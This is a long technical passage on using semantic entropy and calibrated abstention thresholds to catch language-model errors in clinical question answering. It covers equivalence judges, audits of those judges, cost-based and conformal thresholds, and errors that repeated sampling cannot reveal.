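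Suppose the model answers "stroke" four times, "ischaemic stroke" three times and "haemorrhagic stroke" three times. If "stroke" comes first, the other nine answers all match it, and the entropy is 0. If "ischaemic stroke" comes first, the "stroke" answers join its cluster and the haemorrhagic ones form a second, so the entropy is 0.61. Strict two-way entailment would give three clusters and an entropy of 1.09. A clot-dissolving drug can save a patient with an ischaemic stroke but kill one with a haemorrhagic stroke, so it would be dangerous to get an entropy of 0 just because of the order of the answers.

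Comparing every pair of answers removes the dependence on order. *VISTA* (2026), which tests models that read images and text, does this and then puts all answers connected by a chain of matches into one cluster. Under the looser rule, this would always put the answers in the stroke example into a single cluster, because "stroke" links the other two. *HEDGE* (2025) also merges along chains but adds a filter for contradictions, which could keep the two kinds of stroke apart. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which looks for groups that fit the whole pattern of matches, so one wrong match has less effect.

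A builder who keeps the simpler method can shuffle the ten answers a few times and regroup them after each shuffle. If the score crosses the threshold in only some orders, the safe choice is for the system to decline to answer.

The system also needs a rule for what counts as one answer. The triage system pools every diagnosis from five samples, each of which can list several. If all five samples list embolism, pneumonia and pericarditis, the pool contains 15 diagnoses in three equal clusters, and the normalised entropy is 1, its maximum. The system flags anything above 0.5 for closer review, so it would flag this case even though the five lists are identical. Comparing only the first diagnosis in each list, or each list as a whole, avoids this.

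### Clinical and linguistic equivalence

Grouping clinical answers by entailment assumes that two answers either mean the same thing or don't, that this doesn't depend on the patient, and that answers lead to the same care if and only if they mean the same thing. The examples below test these assumptions.

| Two answers | Two-way entailment | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and "apixaban 10 mg twice daily" | Different | Different: the higher dose is for the first week after an embolism |
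| "Drain the left side of the chest" and "drain the right side of the chest" | Different | Different |
| "Start anticoagulation" and "do not start anticoagulation" | Different | Opposite |
| "Eliquis" and "apixaban" | Same, if the judge knows the brand name | Same |
| "Stroke" and "ischaemic stroke" | Different, because only the second entails the first | Depends on the decision |
| "Common cold" and "viral sore throat" | Different | Usually the same: rest, fluids and pain relief |

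In the first three rows, entailment gives the right result in principle, but the answers differ by only a word or a number, which real judges can miss. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers to general questions. A standard embedding model gave the resulting contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. Datta and colleagues' cut-off of 0.75 would merge a pair with that score, although they used a different embedding model. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), a study of medical answers, 37–65% of responses from GPT-4 and Claude also combined high semantic similarity with factual contradictions.

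Small entailment classifiers tend to make the opposite mistake, scoring equivalent answers as different. Hoche and colleagues tested one on pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average score was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equivalent. A model that sometimes explains its diagnosis and sometimes just names it could therefore look uncertain when it isn't.

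Brand names are hard for a different reason, since nothing in the word "Eliquis" indicates apixaban. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work showing that medical knowledge improves entailment classifiers on MedNLI, a set of clinical sentence pairs, so a builder who wants a small classifier should try one with clinical training first. Knowing the active ingredient isn't always enough. Tacrolimus, which prevents rejection of transplanted organs, comes in brands that release the drug at different rates, and a pharmacist can't freely swap one for another.

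The yes-or-no assumption fails when two answers differ in level of detail. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes how entailment runs only from specific terms to general ones, so strict two-way entailment always separates "stroke" from "ischaemic stroke". A doctor deciding whether to give a clot-dissolving drug needs that distinction, but one deciding whether to call the stroke team probably doesn't. In a harmless example from Farquhar and colleagues' own test, some answers gave the exact date when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and others gave only the year. The method put them in different clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

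Telling a judge to overlook detail makes it less likely to separate equivalent answers but more likely to group answers that differ in ways that matter. The VISTA prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences in wording or level of detail, and under the prompt in *Calibrated?*, the judge groups answers that recommend the same drug or drug class. Propranolol and bisoprolol are both beta-blockers, so a judge following the second prompt would group them. That may do no harm for many patients with a fast heartbeat, but it could for a patient with asthma, because propranolol is much more likely than bisoprolol to narrow the airways. Whether the two answers are equivalent depends on the patient, and a judge that sees only the question and the answers may not have the relevant patient information.

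A better prompt for clinical use would state the decision, include the relevant patient facts, and ask whether a clinician would act differently after reading one answer instead of the other. For prescriptions, it is safer not to rely on a model alone. The software can extract the drug, dose, route, frequency and side of the body, convert the units, and keep answers separate if any of these differ. This would match "1 g" with "1,000 mg" but keep "5 mg" separate from "50 mg".

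### How much a better judge helps

Hoche and colleagues argue that the judge limits these methods more than the choice of score does. They trained an embedding model as a new judge, using pairs of a language model's answers to the same question. Two correct answers counted as a match, and a correct and an incorrect answer as a non-match. The new judge raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 over 18 combinations of model and question set. Keeping the old judge and switching to kernel language entropy raised it only to 0.68. The new judge took about 0.03 seconds to compare 20 answers, compared with 1.2 seconds for the old one.

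The gain over a good judge is probably smaller than the gain over the old one. On trivia questions, semantic entropy with the old judge had an AUROC of only 0.58, well below what Phillips and colleagues found on a trivia set with other models. Hoche and colleagues also compared their judge with small classifiers and standard embeddings, but not with a language model prompted to judge equivalence. Their results also depended on the cut-off. AUROC for the discrete version rose from 0.66 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.75 at 0.7, the highest cut-off they tried.

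*Anchor and Check* (2026) gives another reason to doubt off-the-shelf small classifiers. On two sets of short factual questions, replacing simple matching of cleaned-up text with an entailment classifier lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every agreement-based method. When the answer is a single name, text matching may be good enough, and a classifier adds mistakes. That won't carry over to clinical answers with many synonyms, but text matching still belongs among the options a builder compares when choosing a judge.

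### The women's health study

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested the whole method on clinical questions and had specialists check the clusters. The questions came from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and were in a private database, so they shouldn't have been in the model's training data. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and removed those that didn't suit the format or needed an image or table, which left 1,670 of 1,824.

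GPT-4o answered each question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then grouped answers that entailed each other, running at temperature 0 to keep its judgments stable. The researchers compared semantic entropy with perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words were, on average, under the model.

GPT-4o answered about half of the questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. Discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75, but this fell to 0.67 when GPT-4o answered at temperature 0.2. Semantic entropy outperformed perplexity on both knowledge questions and clinical reasoning questions, although GPT-4o answered only 39% of the reasoning questions correctly.

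Three specialists then reviewed a random sample of 105 questions. With their marks, the AUROC was 0.97 for semantic entropy (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.00) and 0.57 for perplexity. The specialists also found that clustering had succeeded on only 30% of the questions.

A question counted as a success only if all the answers in each cluster had the same meaning and no two clusters shared a meaning, so one misplaced answer out of ten was enough for it to fail. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If a judge got 97.4% of pairs right and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 45 right on only about 30% of questions. The low success rate could therefore come from a judge that is usually right about individual pairs, or from a much worse one whose errors are concentrated in certain questions.

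Scores from imperfect clusters can still rank questions usefully. If a judge splits a few answers on every question, all the scores go up and the order changes little. *Calibrated?* similarly argues that semantic entropy needs a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one, though the study did no large-scale check of its clusters. The argument is fair for comparing averages over many questions, but weaker when a threshold decides what a physician sees about one patient, because a single grouping error can reverse that decision.

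### Why the study has two AUROCs

The 0.76 comes from answers marked by a language model, and the 0.97 from answers marked by specialists. The model counted an answer as correct if it and the reference answer entailed each other. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that the model was poor at this comparison, and that 0.76 therefore understates how well semantic entropy works.

The specialists' marks differed from the model's. On the 21 reviewed questions where all ten answers fell in one cluster, the specialists marked 19 right and the model marked 18 right. On the 19 questions with two clusters, the specialists marked the largest cluster right twice and the model did so six times. Under the specialists' marks, nearly every correct answer therefore had the lowest possible entropy, which is why the AUROC was close to 1.

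The 0.97 is still uncertain because the published percentages imply only 22 correct answers among the 105, and 19 of those came from questions with a single cluster. The sample also seems to have been harder than the full set, since accuracy by the model's own marking was about 30% on these questions and 50% overall.

The specialists' marks may also have depended on the clustering. They judged whether each cluster's meaning matched the true answer, and a cluster with mixed meanings is hard to call a match even if it contains the right answer. On the two-cluster questions, they marked the largest cluster right twice but the single answer with the lowest perplexity right seven times. Failed clustering could therefore have made high-entropy answers look wrong more often, which would raise the AUROC. The 0.76 from 1,670 questions is the safer figure to plan with, even though a flawed judge marked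 those answers.

### When the judge also marks the answers

Evaluations usually judge whether an answer is correct by checking whether it means the same as a reference answer, so most use an equivalence judge twice. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 grade single-sentence answers this way. Penny-Dimri and colleagues had the language model grade its own answers, as did a test on radiology questions.

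Errors in the two steps can hide each other. Suppose all ten answers to a question are correct, but five say "pulmonary embolism" and five say "a clot in the lung", and the judge treats these as different. The entropy is then 0.69. Penny-Dimri and colleagues counted a question as wrong if two clusters tied for largest, so this one would be a high-entropy error. That counts in the score's favour in the AUROC, although a real system might have withheld a correct answer.

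A lenient judge causes the same problem in reverse. If it doesn't distinguish KRAS G12C from KRAS G12D, it puts the sotorasib answers in one cluster, which gives an entropy of 0, and then marks a G12D answer correct against a reference of G12C. The evaluation records a correct, low-entropy answer even though the pharmacist was given the wrong mutation.

Changing the definition of a correct answer doesn't expose these errors. Penny-Dimri and colleagues tried four definitions, from requiring every answer in the largest cluster to match the reference to requiring only one. Accuracy changed significantly but AUROC did not, and the same model did the matching each time.

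The marking rule can also favour one system over another. In the test of the triage system, a case counted as correct if any diagnosis in the pooled list matched the true one. The full version pooled five samples and the baseline had one, so part of the reported gain of 11.3 percentage points could come from having more guesses. Simple rules can also misjudge answers. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string of text. When they checked 750 responses by hand, the rule was right more than 95% of the time in English, compared with more than 88% in the other languages.

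In a clinical test, clinicians should mark the displayed answers against the reference without seeing the clusters or the score. If there are too many answers to mark by hand, a different model can mark them, and clinicians can check a random sample of its marks.

### How to audit the judge

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) includes a small audit. The researchers took 100 general-knowledge questions with ten answers each, had Claude 4.5 check the clusters, and then reviewed its judgments themselves. The remaining errors came to about 6%, mostly false splits of answers that expressed a lack of knowledge in different words. A builder can remove many of those by separating refusals before clustering. But people who review another judge's decisions may be too ready to accept them, so a clinical audit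 should start with unlabelled pairs:

1. Write down what counts as equivalent for each type of question, such as diagnosis, dosing or referral.
2. Collect several hundred questions like those the system will receive, and draw one or two pairs of answers from each. Many pairs from one question would mostly repeat the same difficulty.
3. Add pairs that differ only in a dose, a side of the body, a negation or a brand name, and report them separately, because they will be more common in the audit than in use.
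4. Have two clinicians label each pair without seeing the judge's decision or each other's, and have a third settle disagreements. Record how often the first two disagree.
5. Calculate the false-split rate, which is the share of equivalent pairs that the judge separates, and the false-merge rate, which is the share of different pairs that it joins.
6. Break down both rates by language and type of question.

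Suppose the clinicians label 400 pairs, 250 as equivalent and 150 as different. The judge labels 30 of the equivalent pairs as different, a false-split rate of 12%, and 9 of the different pairs as equivalent, a false-merge rate of 6%. It agrees with the clinicians on 90% of all pairs. Of the 150 different pairs, 120 concern diagnoses and 30 concern doses. The judge wrongly merges 3 of the diagnosis pairs and 6 of the dose pairs, so its false-merge rate is 2.5% for diagnoses and 20% for doses. This makes it unsuitable for dosing questions, which a reader could not tell from the overall agreement and false-merge rates.

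Small groups need more pairs than they usually get. If the judge made no false merges in 30 dosing pairs, the true rate could still be almost 10%. It takes about 300 pairs without a false merge to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The breakdown also matters for setting the threshold. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* points out that frequent false splits push entropy up, which can partly cancel the underestimate that comes from small samples. A threshold chosen on local cases can correct for a bias that is the same everywhere, but not for one that is large for long English answers, small for short ones, and different again in Bengali. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) treats this problem mathematically. When a judge recognises matches better for some meanings than for others, this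 changes how accurate even the best estimate of entropy can be from a given number of samples.

To measure how many decisions the judge's errors change, which error rates for pairs don't show, clinicians can group all ten answers by meaning for perhaps 100 of the questions. The builder can then recompute each question's score from the clinicians' clusters and count how often it falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the judge's score, keeping wrongly answered cases apart from wrongly declined ones. A judge that misplaces many answers may be acceptable if it reverses few decisions, but not if it wrongly releases dosing answers.

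## Choosing the threshold for declining

The thresholds in the examples so far, such as 0.2 for the sotorasib question and 0.6 or 1.0 for the chest pain patient, were arbitrary. The builder of a real system has to justify the threshold, either by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the burden of a handoff or by setting an error rate that the hospital will accept.

### The cost rule

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong. Showing it costs $p$ times the cost of an error, on average, while handing the case over costs the same amount every time. The system should therefore answer only if

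$$p \times C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{handoff}}, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{C_{\text{handoff}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

Under Chow's rule, the system declines when the probability $p$ that its answer is wrong exceeds the loss from a handoff divided by the loss from an error. If an error is 20 times as bad as a handoff, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. An answer with a 3% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 0.6 handoffs, so the system should show it. At 8% the expected loss is 1.6 handoffs, so it should decline. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls. An estimate of $p$ can be rough at 1% or 60% as long as it is accurate near 5%.

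It is hard to set the ratio between the harm of a wrong answer and the burden of a handoff. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the two may have different units, and here one is harm to a patient and the other is a few minutes of a colleague's time. It may be easier to ask clinicians how many correct answers they would give up to stop one wrong answer. At a 5% cut-off, declining 20 borderline cases stops one wrong answer on average and withholds 19 right ones. The ratio can also differ by type of question. If a dosing error is as bad as 100 handoffs, the cut-off for dosing questions is 1%.

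The rule assumes that a handoff always ends in the right answer. If the clinician would get the case wrong with probability $q$, and that error is just as harmful, the cut-off rises to $C_{\text{handoff}}/C_{\text{error}} + q$. If $C_{\text{error}}$ is 20 times $C_{\text{handoff}}$ and clinicians get 3% of cases wrong, the system should answer whenever its own error probability is below 8%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the same rule in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For $t = 0.95$ the penalty is 19 points. This matches a cost ratio of 20, because a correct answer saves one handoff, while a wrong answer is as bad as 20 handoffs but also saves one, for a net loss of 19. The proposal is meant for benchmark grading, and it works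 as an abstention rule only if the model can judge its own chance of being right.

### Turning a score into an error probability

Entropy can rank cases differently from the probability of error. The chest pain answers, split six, three and one, have an entropy of 0.90, while a split of seven, one, one and one has a higher entropy of 0.94. Yet if the shares were accurate probabilities, the leading answer would be wrong 40% of the time in the first case and only 30% in the second. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, studied bounds that link the two quantities, but a bound only limits the error probability to a range.

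The share of answers in the largest cluster looks more like a probability, and for some models it can be read as one. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question from models of many sizes, in over 650 evaluations. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, the share matched accuracy well when the models answered without reasoning first. Among questions where 70% of the answers agreed, the leading answer was right about 70% of the time. Instruction-tuned models, the kind that a clinical product would use, were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident. Written reasoning could instead make the share too low. When base models reasoned first on school mathematics, the leading answer was nearly always right, even if only a weak plurality of the answers agreed on it. The same share, such as 0.6, can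 therefore correspond to very different error rates, depending on the model and the prompt.

A builder has to measure the error rate at each uncertainty score on labelled local cases. The table uses invented data for 1,000 questions, with ten sampled answers per question and entropy calculated using natural logarithms.

| Entropy | Questions | Wrong | Error rate in this row | Coverage if the system answers this row and those above | Error rate among answered cases |
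|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all agree) | 500 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.33 (nine to one) | 150 | 12 | 8% | 65% | 3.4% |
| 0.50–0.69 | 100 | 18 | 18% | 75% | 5.3% |
| 0.80–1.20 | 100 | 35 | 35% | 85% | 8.8% |
| Above 1.20 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 100% | 16.5% |

The chest pain patient falls in the fourth row, where 35% of the answers are wrong. If one wrong answer is as bad as 20 handoffs, the system should answer only when all ten samples agree. The total loss is then 10 errors at 20 each plus 500 handoffs, or 700. Answering the second row as well raises it to 790. The loss would be 1,000 if the system handed over every case and 3,300 if it answered every case.

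When rows hold too few cases for a stable error rate, logistic regression can fit a smooth curve from score to error probability. It can also combine several scores into one, although Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that this raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses a more flexible model, a random forest, to predict the risk of machine-written radiology reports from semantic entropy and other scores. The risk is based on how a report's findings for 14 conditions compare with those in a human expert's report.

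### The curve of error rate against coverage

The last two columns of the table give points on the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. A builder draws the curve by sorting the labelled cases from the lowest score to the highest and recalculating both numbers after adding each group of tied cases. To choose a threshold for a target error rate, the builder finds the highest coverage at which the error rate is at or below the target. For a 5% target, that is 65% coverage, so the system answers when at least nine of the ten samples agree. A hospital that can review only 250 of the 1,000 cases would instead start from 75% coverage and accept an error rate of 5.3%.

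Franc and colleagues proved that fixing a cost, a target error rate or a target coverage leads to the same kind of rule, which is to answer when the error probability is below some cut-off. But the cut-offs differ. A 5% target error rate allows the nine-to-one answers, which are wrong 8% of the time, because the unanimous answers bring the average down, whereas a cost ratio of 20 excludes them. A builder who sets a 5% limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to the average error rate or to the error probability of each answer.

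No threshold can remove the errors at the left end of the curve, where all the samples agree, without declining every question. When Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores never brought the error rate down to 15% at useful coverage. Thresholds tuned on calibration data to meet stricter targets gave error rates well above those targets on new questions. On the MedQA questions where 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, a system that only counts votes would have to hand over every question at a cost ratio of 20.

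The model's overall error rate sets another limit. Suppose a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions and the target among answered cases is $\alpha$. Even a perfect score, which declines only wrong answers, has to decline enough of them to reach the target. Kotte gives the minimum share of declined cases as

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For the invented questions and a 5% target, the minimum share to decline is (0.165 − 0.05)/0.95, or 12%. On the actual curve, meeting the target means declining 35%, and a better uncertainty score could narrow that gap. If even the minimum is more than the clinicians can take on, the hospital needs a better model, because no threshold will help.

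Studies often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, which, according to Franc and colleagues, is the expected error rate when the target coverage is drawn at random. A hospital works at one coverage, so it should compare uncertainty scores at that coverage.

### The radiology study

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed thresholds on 706 questions about images. Five hundred came from VQA-Med 2019, a public benchmark with equal numbers of questions about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ shown and the abnormality. The other 206 were about hospital images, each with a diagnosis agreed on by four radiologists.

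GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times at temperature 1. The same model then compared its answers in pairs and grouped those that entailed each other. To measure accuracy, each model answered every question once more at temperature 0.1. A medical student trained by two senior radiologists checked these answers and referred uncertain cases to the radiologists.

The researchers set thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3 on entropy calculated with base-10 logarithms. These are about a half and a quarter of the maximum, which is 1.18 for 15 answers. With natural logarithms, the thresholds would be 1.38 and 0.69. The chest pain answers, with a base-10 entropy of 0.39, would pass the looser threshold of 0.6 and fail the stricter one of 0.3.

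The published percentages give these counts:

| Model and threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Wrong answers removed | Right answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 706 | 365 | 341 | 51.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 | 329 | 170 | 65.9% | 171 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 | 255 | 79 | 76.3% | 262 | 110 |
| GPT-4.1, none | 706 | 387 | 319 | 54.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 | 378 | 248 | 60.4% | 71 | 9 |
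| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 | 341 | 158 | 68.3% | 161 | 46 |

Two of these accuracies differ from those printed in the paper. The paper gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter threshold, but its rows for the two datasets add up to 341 correct answers out of 499, or 68.3%. This also matches the stated gain of 13.5 points over 54.8%. The same check gives 65.9% for GPT-4o at the looser threshold, instead of the printed 62.9%.

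At the stricter threshold of 0.3, the filter removed 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, leaving 47% coverage. For GPT-4.1, whose answers varied less, it removed only about half of the wrong answers and left 71% coverage. GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.6 and GPT-4.1 at 0.3 each answered 499 questions, with similar accuracies of 65.9% and 68.3%. A hospital that changes models therefore has to set the threshold again, as Wienholt and colleagues also advise.

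The researchers suggest a threshold of around 0.3 for diagnostic decision support, but the cost rule doesn't support relying on GPT-4o at that threshold. The model answered 334 questions, 79 of them wrongly, which beats handing over everything only if an error is less than 4.2 times as bad as a handoff (334/79). Relaxing the threshold to 0.6 adds 165 answers, 91 of them wrong, so that step is worthwhile only if an error is less than 1.8 times as bad as a handoff. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and say it doesn't establish clinically practical operating points. They also call the results a best case, because someone had already picked the most informative slice from each three-dimensional scan.

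Each question cost about $0.72 with GPT-4o, of which $0.11 was for sampling and $0.61 for the 210 entailment checks. With all the calls in each stage running at once, the process took about 6 seconds, compared with 3 for a single call.

### One threshold for different kinds of question

The 76.3% hides large differences between kinds of question. These are GPT-4o's results at the stricter threshold:

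| Kind of question | Accuracy without filter | Answered | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 114 of 125 | 84.2% |
| Imaging plane | 71.2% | 105 of 125 | 79.0% |
| Organ | 69.6% | 75 of 125 | 77.3% |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 11 of 125 | 36.4% |
| Diagnosis from a CT scan | 35.0% | 5 of 60 | 20.0% |
| Diagnosis, all hospital images | 34.0% | 29 of 206 | 48.3% |

The system answered 5 of the 60 CT questions and got one right. On abnormality questions, it got 4 of 11 right. With GPT-4.1, the filter lowered accuracy on abnormality questions from 12.8% to 9.7%. These groups are too small to tell whether filtering helps or harms accuracy, but the answers were clearly unreliable.

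Most of the overall gain came from a change in the mix of questions. Questions about the type of scan, the plane and the organ made up 53% of all questions but 88% of those GPT-4o answered. If the system had answered the same number from this easy group and the same number from the remaining, diagnostic group, but picked them at random within each, its accuracy would have been about 68%. So roughly 17 of the 24.6 points came from answering a smaller share of diagnostic questions, and 8 from telling right answers from wrong ones within each group. Radiologists rarely need help to see that an image is a CT scan, and a hospital could get much of the 17-point gain by not offering the system for diagnosis at all.

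Kotte's formula leads to the same recommendation for abnormality questions. GPT-4o got 86.4% of them wrong, so even with a perfect uncertainty score it would have to decline 85% of them to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. With the actual score, it declined 91%, and 64% of its remaining answers were wrong.

If a group is worth keeping, it can have its own threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed this for classifiers, after finding that Chow's single cut-off is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. With accurate probabilities, one cut-off would work for all groups that have the same costs. But an entropy of 0.3 can correspond to a 16% error rate for one kind of question and a 64% rate for another, and a single entropy threshold would accept both or decline both.

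### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold read from the curve tends to do worse on new cases, partly because the builder picks the point where the labelled cases happened to look good. Some of the threshold's apparent performance can therefore be luck even when the score is good, and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from whether the score is useful.

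Conformal methods use labelled calibration cases to choose a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any model and any score, as long as future cases come from the same population. A poor score makes the system decline more often but doesn't break the guarantee. However, the guarantee depends on the method, and three of the methods give different results for the same 5% target.

**Conformal risk control** limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, spell out that an abstention counts as no loss. With $n$ calibration cases, of which the system would answer $W$ wrongly at a given threshold, the method picks the highest threshold for which

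$$\frac{W + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

For the 1,000 invented questions and $\alpha = 5\%$, this allows up to 49 wrong answers. The threshold falls after the third row, where 40 of the 750 answers are wrong, so the error rate among answered cases is 5.3%. That rate can exceed $\alpha$ by much more. A system that answers only 100 of the 1,000 questions and gets 49 wrong also passes.

**Learn-then-Test** can limit the error rate among answered cases, which is usually what a clinician would take "5%" to mean. Wang and colleagues used it in these steps:

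1. Choose the target $\alpha$, an accepted chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, and a list of candidate thresholds, all before looking at the calibration cases.
2. For each threshold, count the $n_c$ answered cases and the $E_c$ errors among them.
3. Calculate the probability that a system with a true error rate of exactly $\alpha$ would make $E_c$ errors or fewer in $n_c$ cases.
4. Accept the threshold if that probability is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of candidates. The division allows for the extra chances of a lucky result.
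5. Use the accepted threshold with the highest coverage. If none passes, the system declines everything.

With $\alpha = 5\%$, $\delta = 10\%$ and the five rows of the invented table as candidates, each probability must be at most 0.02. The unanimous answers have 10 errors in 500, which gives a probability of 0.0005 and passes. Adding the nine-to-one answers makes 22 errors in 650, which gives a probability of 0.03 and fails, although the observed error rate is only 3.4%. The system therefore answers half of the questions, compared with 65% when the threshold is read directly from the curve.

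*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two other methods that limit the error rate among answered cases. COIN calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate. LEC requires the expected number of wrong answers to be at most $\alpha$ times the expected number of answers. LEC is less conservative, so it tends to decline fewer cases.

**Conformal prediction sets** are lists of options that contain the right one with a chosen probability. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, researchers used 30% of their medical multiple-choice questions for calibration and aimed for lists that contained the right option at least 90% of the time. Accuracy was lower when lists were larger, so a system could answer when the list has one option and decline when it has more. But the 90% applies to all lists together, so more than 10% of the displayed answers can be wrong. For example,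 if 60 of 100 lists have a single option and all 10 misses fall among them, 17% of the displayed answers are wrong. The method also needs token probabilities, so the researchers could not apply it to OpenAI's reasoning models.

Tests on medical questions show how much an error guarantee can reduce coverage. On MedQA, Wang and colleagues found that naive calibration for a 10% target gave an error rate of 15.7% on new questions. When they applied Learn-then-Test to all the questions together, no threshold passed at any target from 5% to 20%. They then calibrated the unanimous questions separately, using a score based on the model's reasons and on whether it kept its answers when given contrary evidence. With a 15% target, the system could answer 55% of those questions, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong. A larger calibration set of 875 unanimous questions raised the share it could answer to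 89%. In tests of models that read images, *IntroConformal* (2026) also found that more calibration data reduced abstention, with most of the reduction between 100 and 200 examples.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and the best method certified a threshold for only 80 of them. Most of the models were wrong too often to meet the targets. Over five random splits of the data, only 1 of 409 certified thresholds led to an error rate above its target on the test cases.

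### How a valid guarantee can mislead

The guarantee covers only errors that the calibration labels record. Liu and colleagues studied systems that turn a question into a database query. The usual check runs the query on one database and compares the result with the expected one, but a wrong query can return the right result by chance. When experts judged the answers, thresholds calibrated for a 10% risk gave risks of 20.0% and 17.2% for two models. A clinical system could also exceed its target risk if its calibration labels come from a judge that too readily accepts answers as equivalent.

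A calibrated threshold also fails when future cases differ from the calibration cases. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. The threshold is calculated from how often answers with a given score were wrong in the calibration set, and that frequency may not hold for a new specialty, a new patient population or an updated model. The same problem arises if a builder picks the prompt, score or judge that does best on the calibration cases and then calibrates the threshold on them, since those cases no longer resemble new ones.

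Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't fix the failed transfers in Kotte's test. A monitor that also received feedback on whether declined answers would have been right never exceeded the target, but it did so by declining whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) offers a guarantee for partial feedback, with an allowance that shrinks as cases accumulate. For 100 candidate rules and 1,000 cases, the allowance is about 7 percentage points before constant factors, which is larger than a 5% target, so early patients would get little protection.

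Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average error rate over many patients. Suppose a hospital certifies an error rate of at most 5% for a system that answers when at least nine of ten samples agree. In the invented table, an answer based on a nine-to-one split still has an 8% chance of being wrong, so a physician would be mistaken to read the certificate as a 5% limit for that patient. With enough labelled CT cases, the hospital could calibrate separately for CT questions, but the resulting limit would still apply to an average over easy and hard scans.

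## Errors that repeated sampling does not reveal

A calibrated threshold still lets through any wrong answer that the model gives every time. Suppose a nurse records a child's weight as 66 kg when the scale read 66 pounds, which is 30 kg. The system asks the model ten times for a dose of paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram. All ten answers are 990 mg, but the correct dose is 450 mg. The entropy of the answers is 0, so the system shows the answer.

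Consistent errors can also come from the model's training. A shellfish allergy doesn't rule out the iodine-based dye used in CT scans, but many people, including some clinicians, believe it does. If that claim appears often enough in the training text, a model can repeat it in every sample. Outdated guidelines cause the same problem. Doctors used to recommend daily low-dose aspirin to many healthy older people to prevent a first heart attack, until new trials led guideline writers to advise against starting it. If the training text contains more of the old advice than the new, every sample can repeat the old advice.

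A model can also misread a case the same way every time. In a clinical note, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. If the note means mitral stenosis but the model reads it as multiple sclerosis in all ten samples, the answers will match but be about the wrong disease.

### How common consistent errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's answer at temperature 0. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

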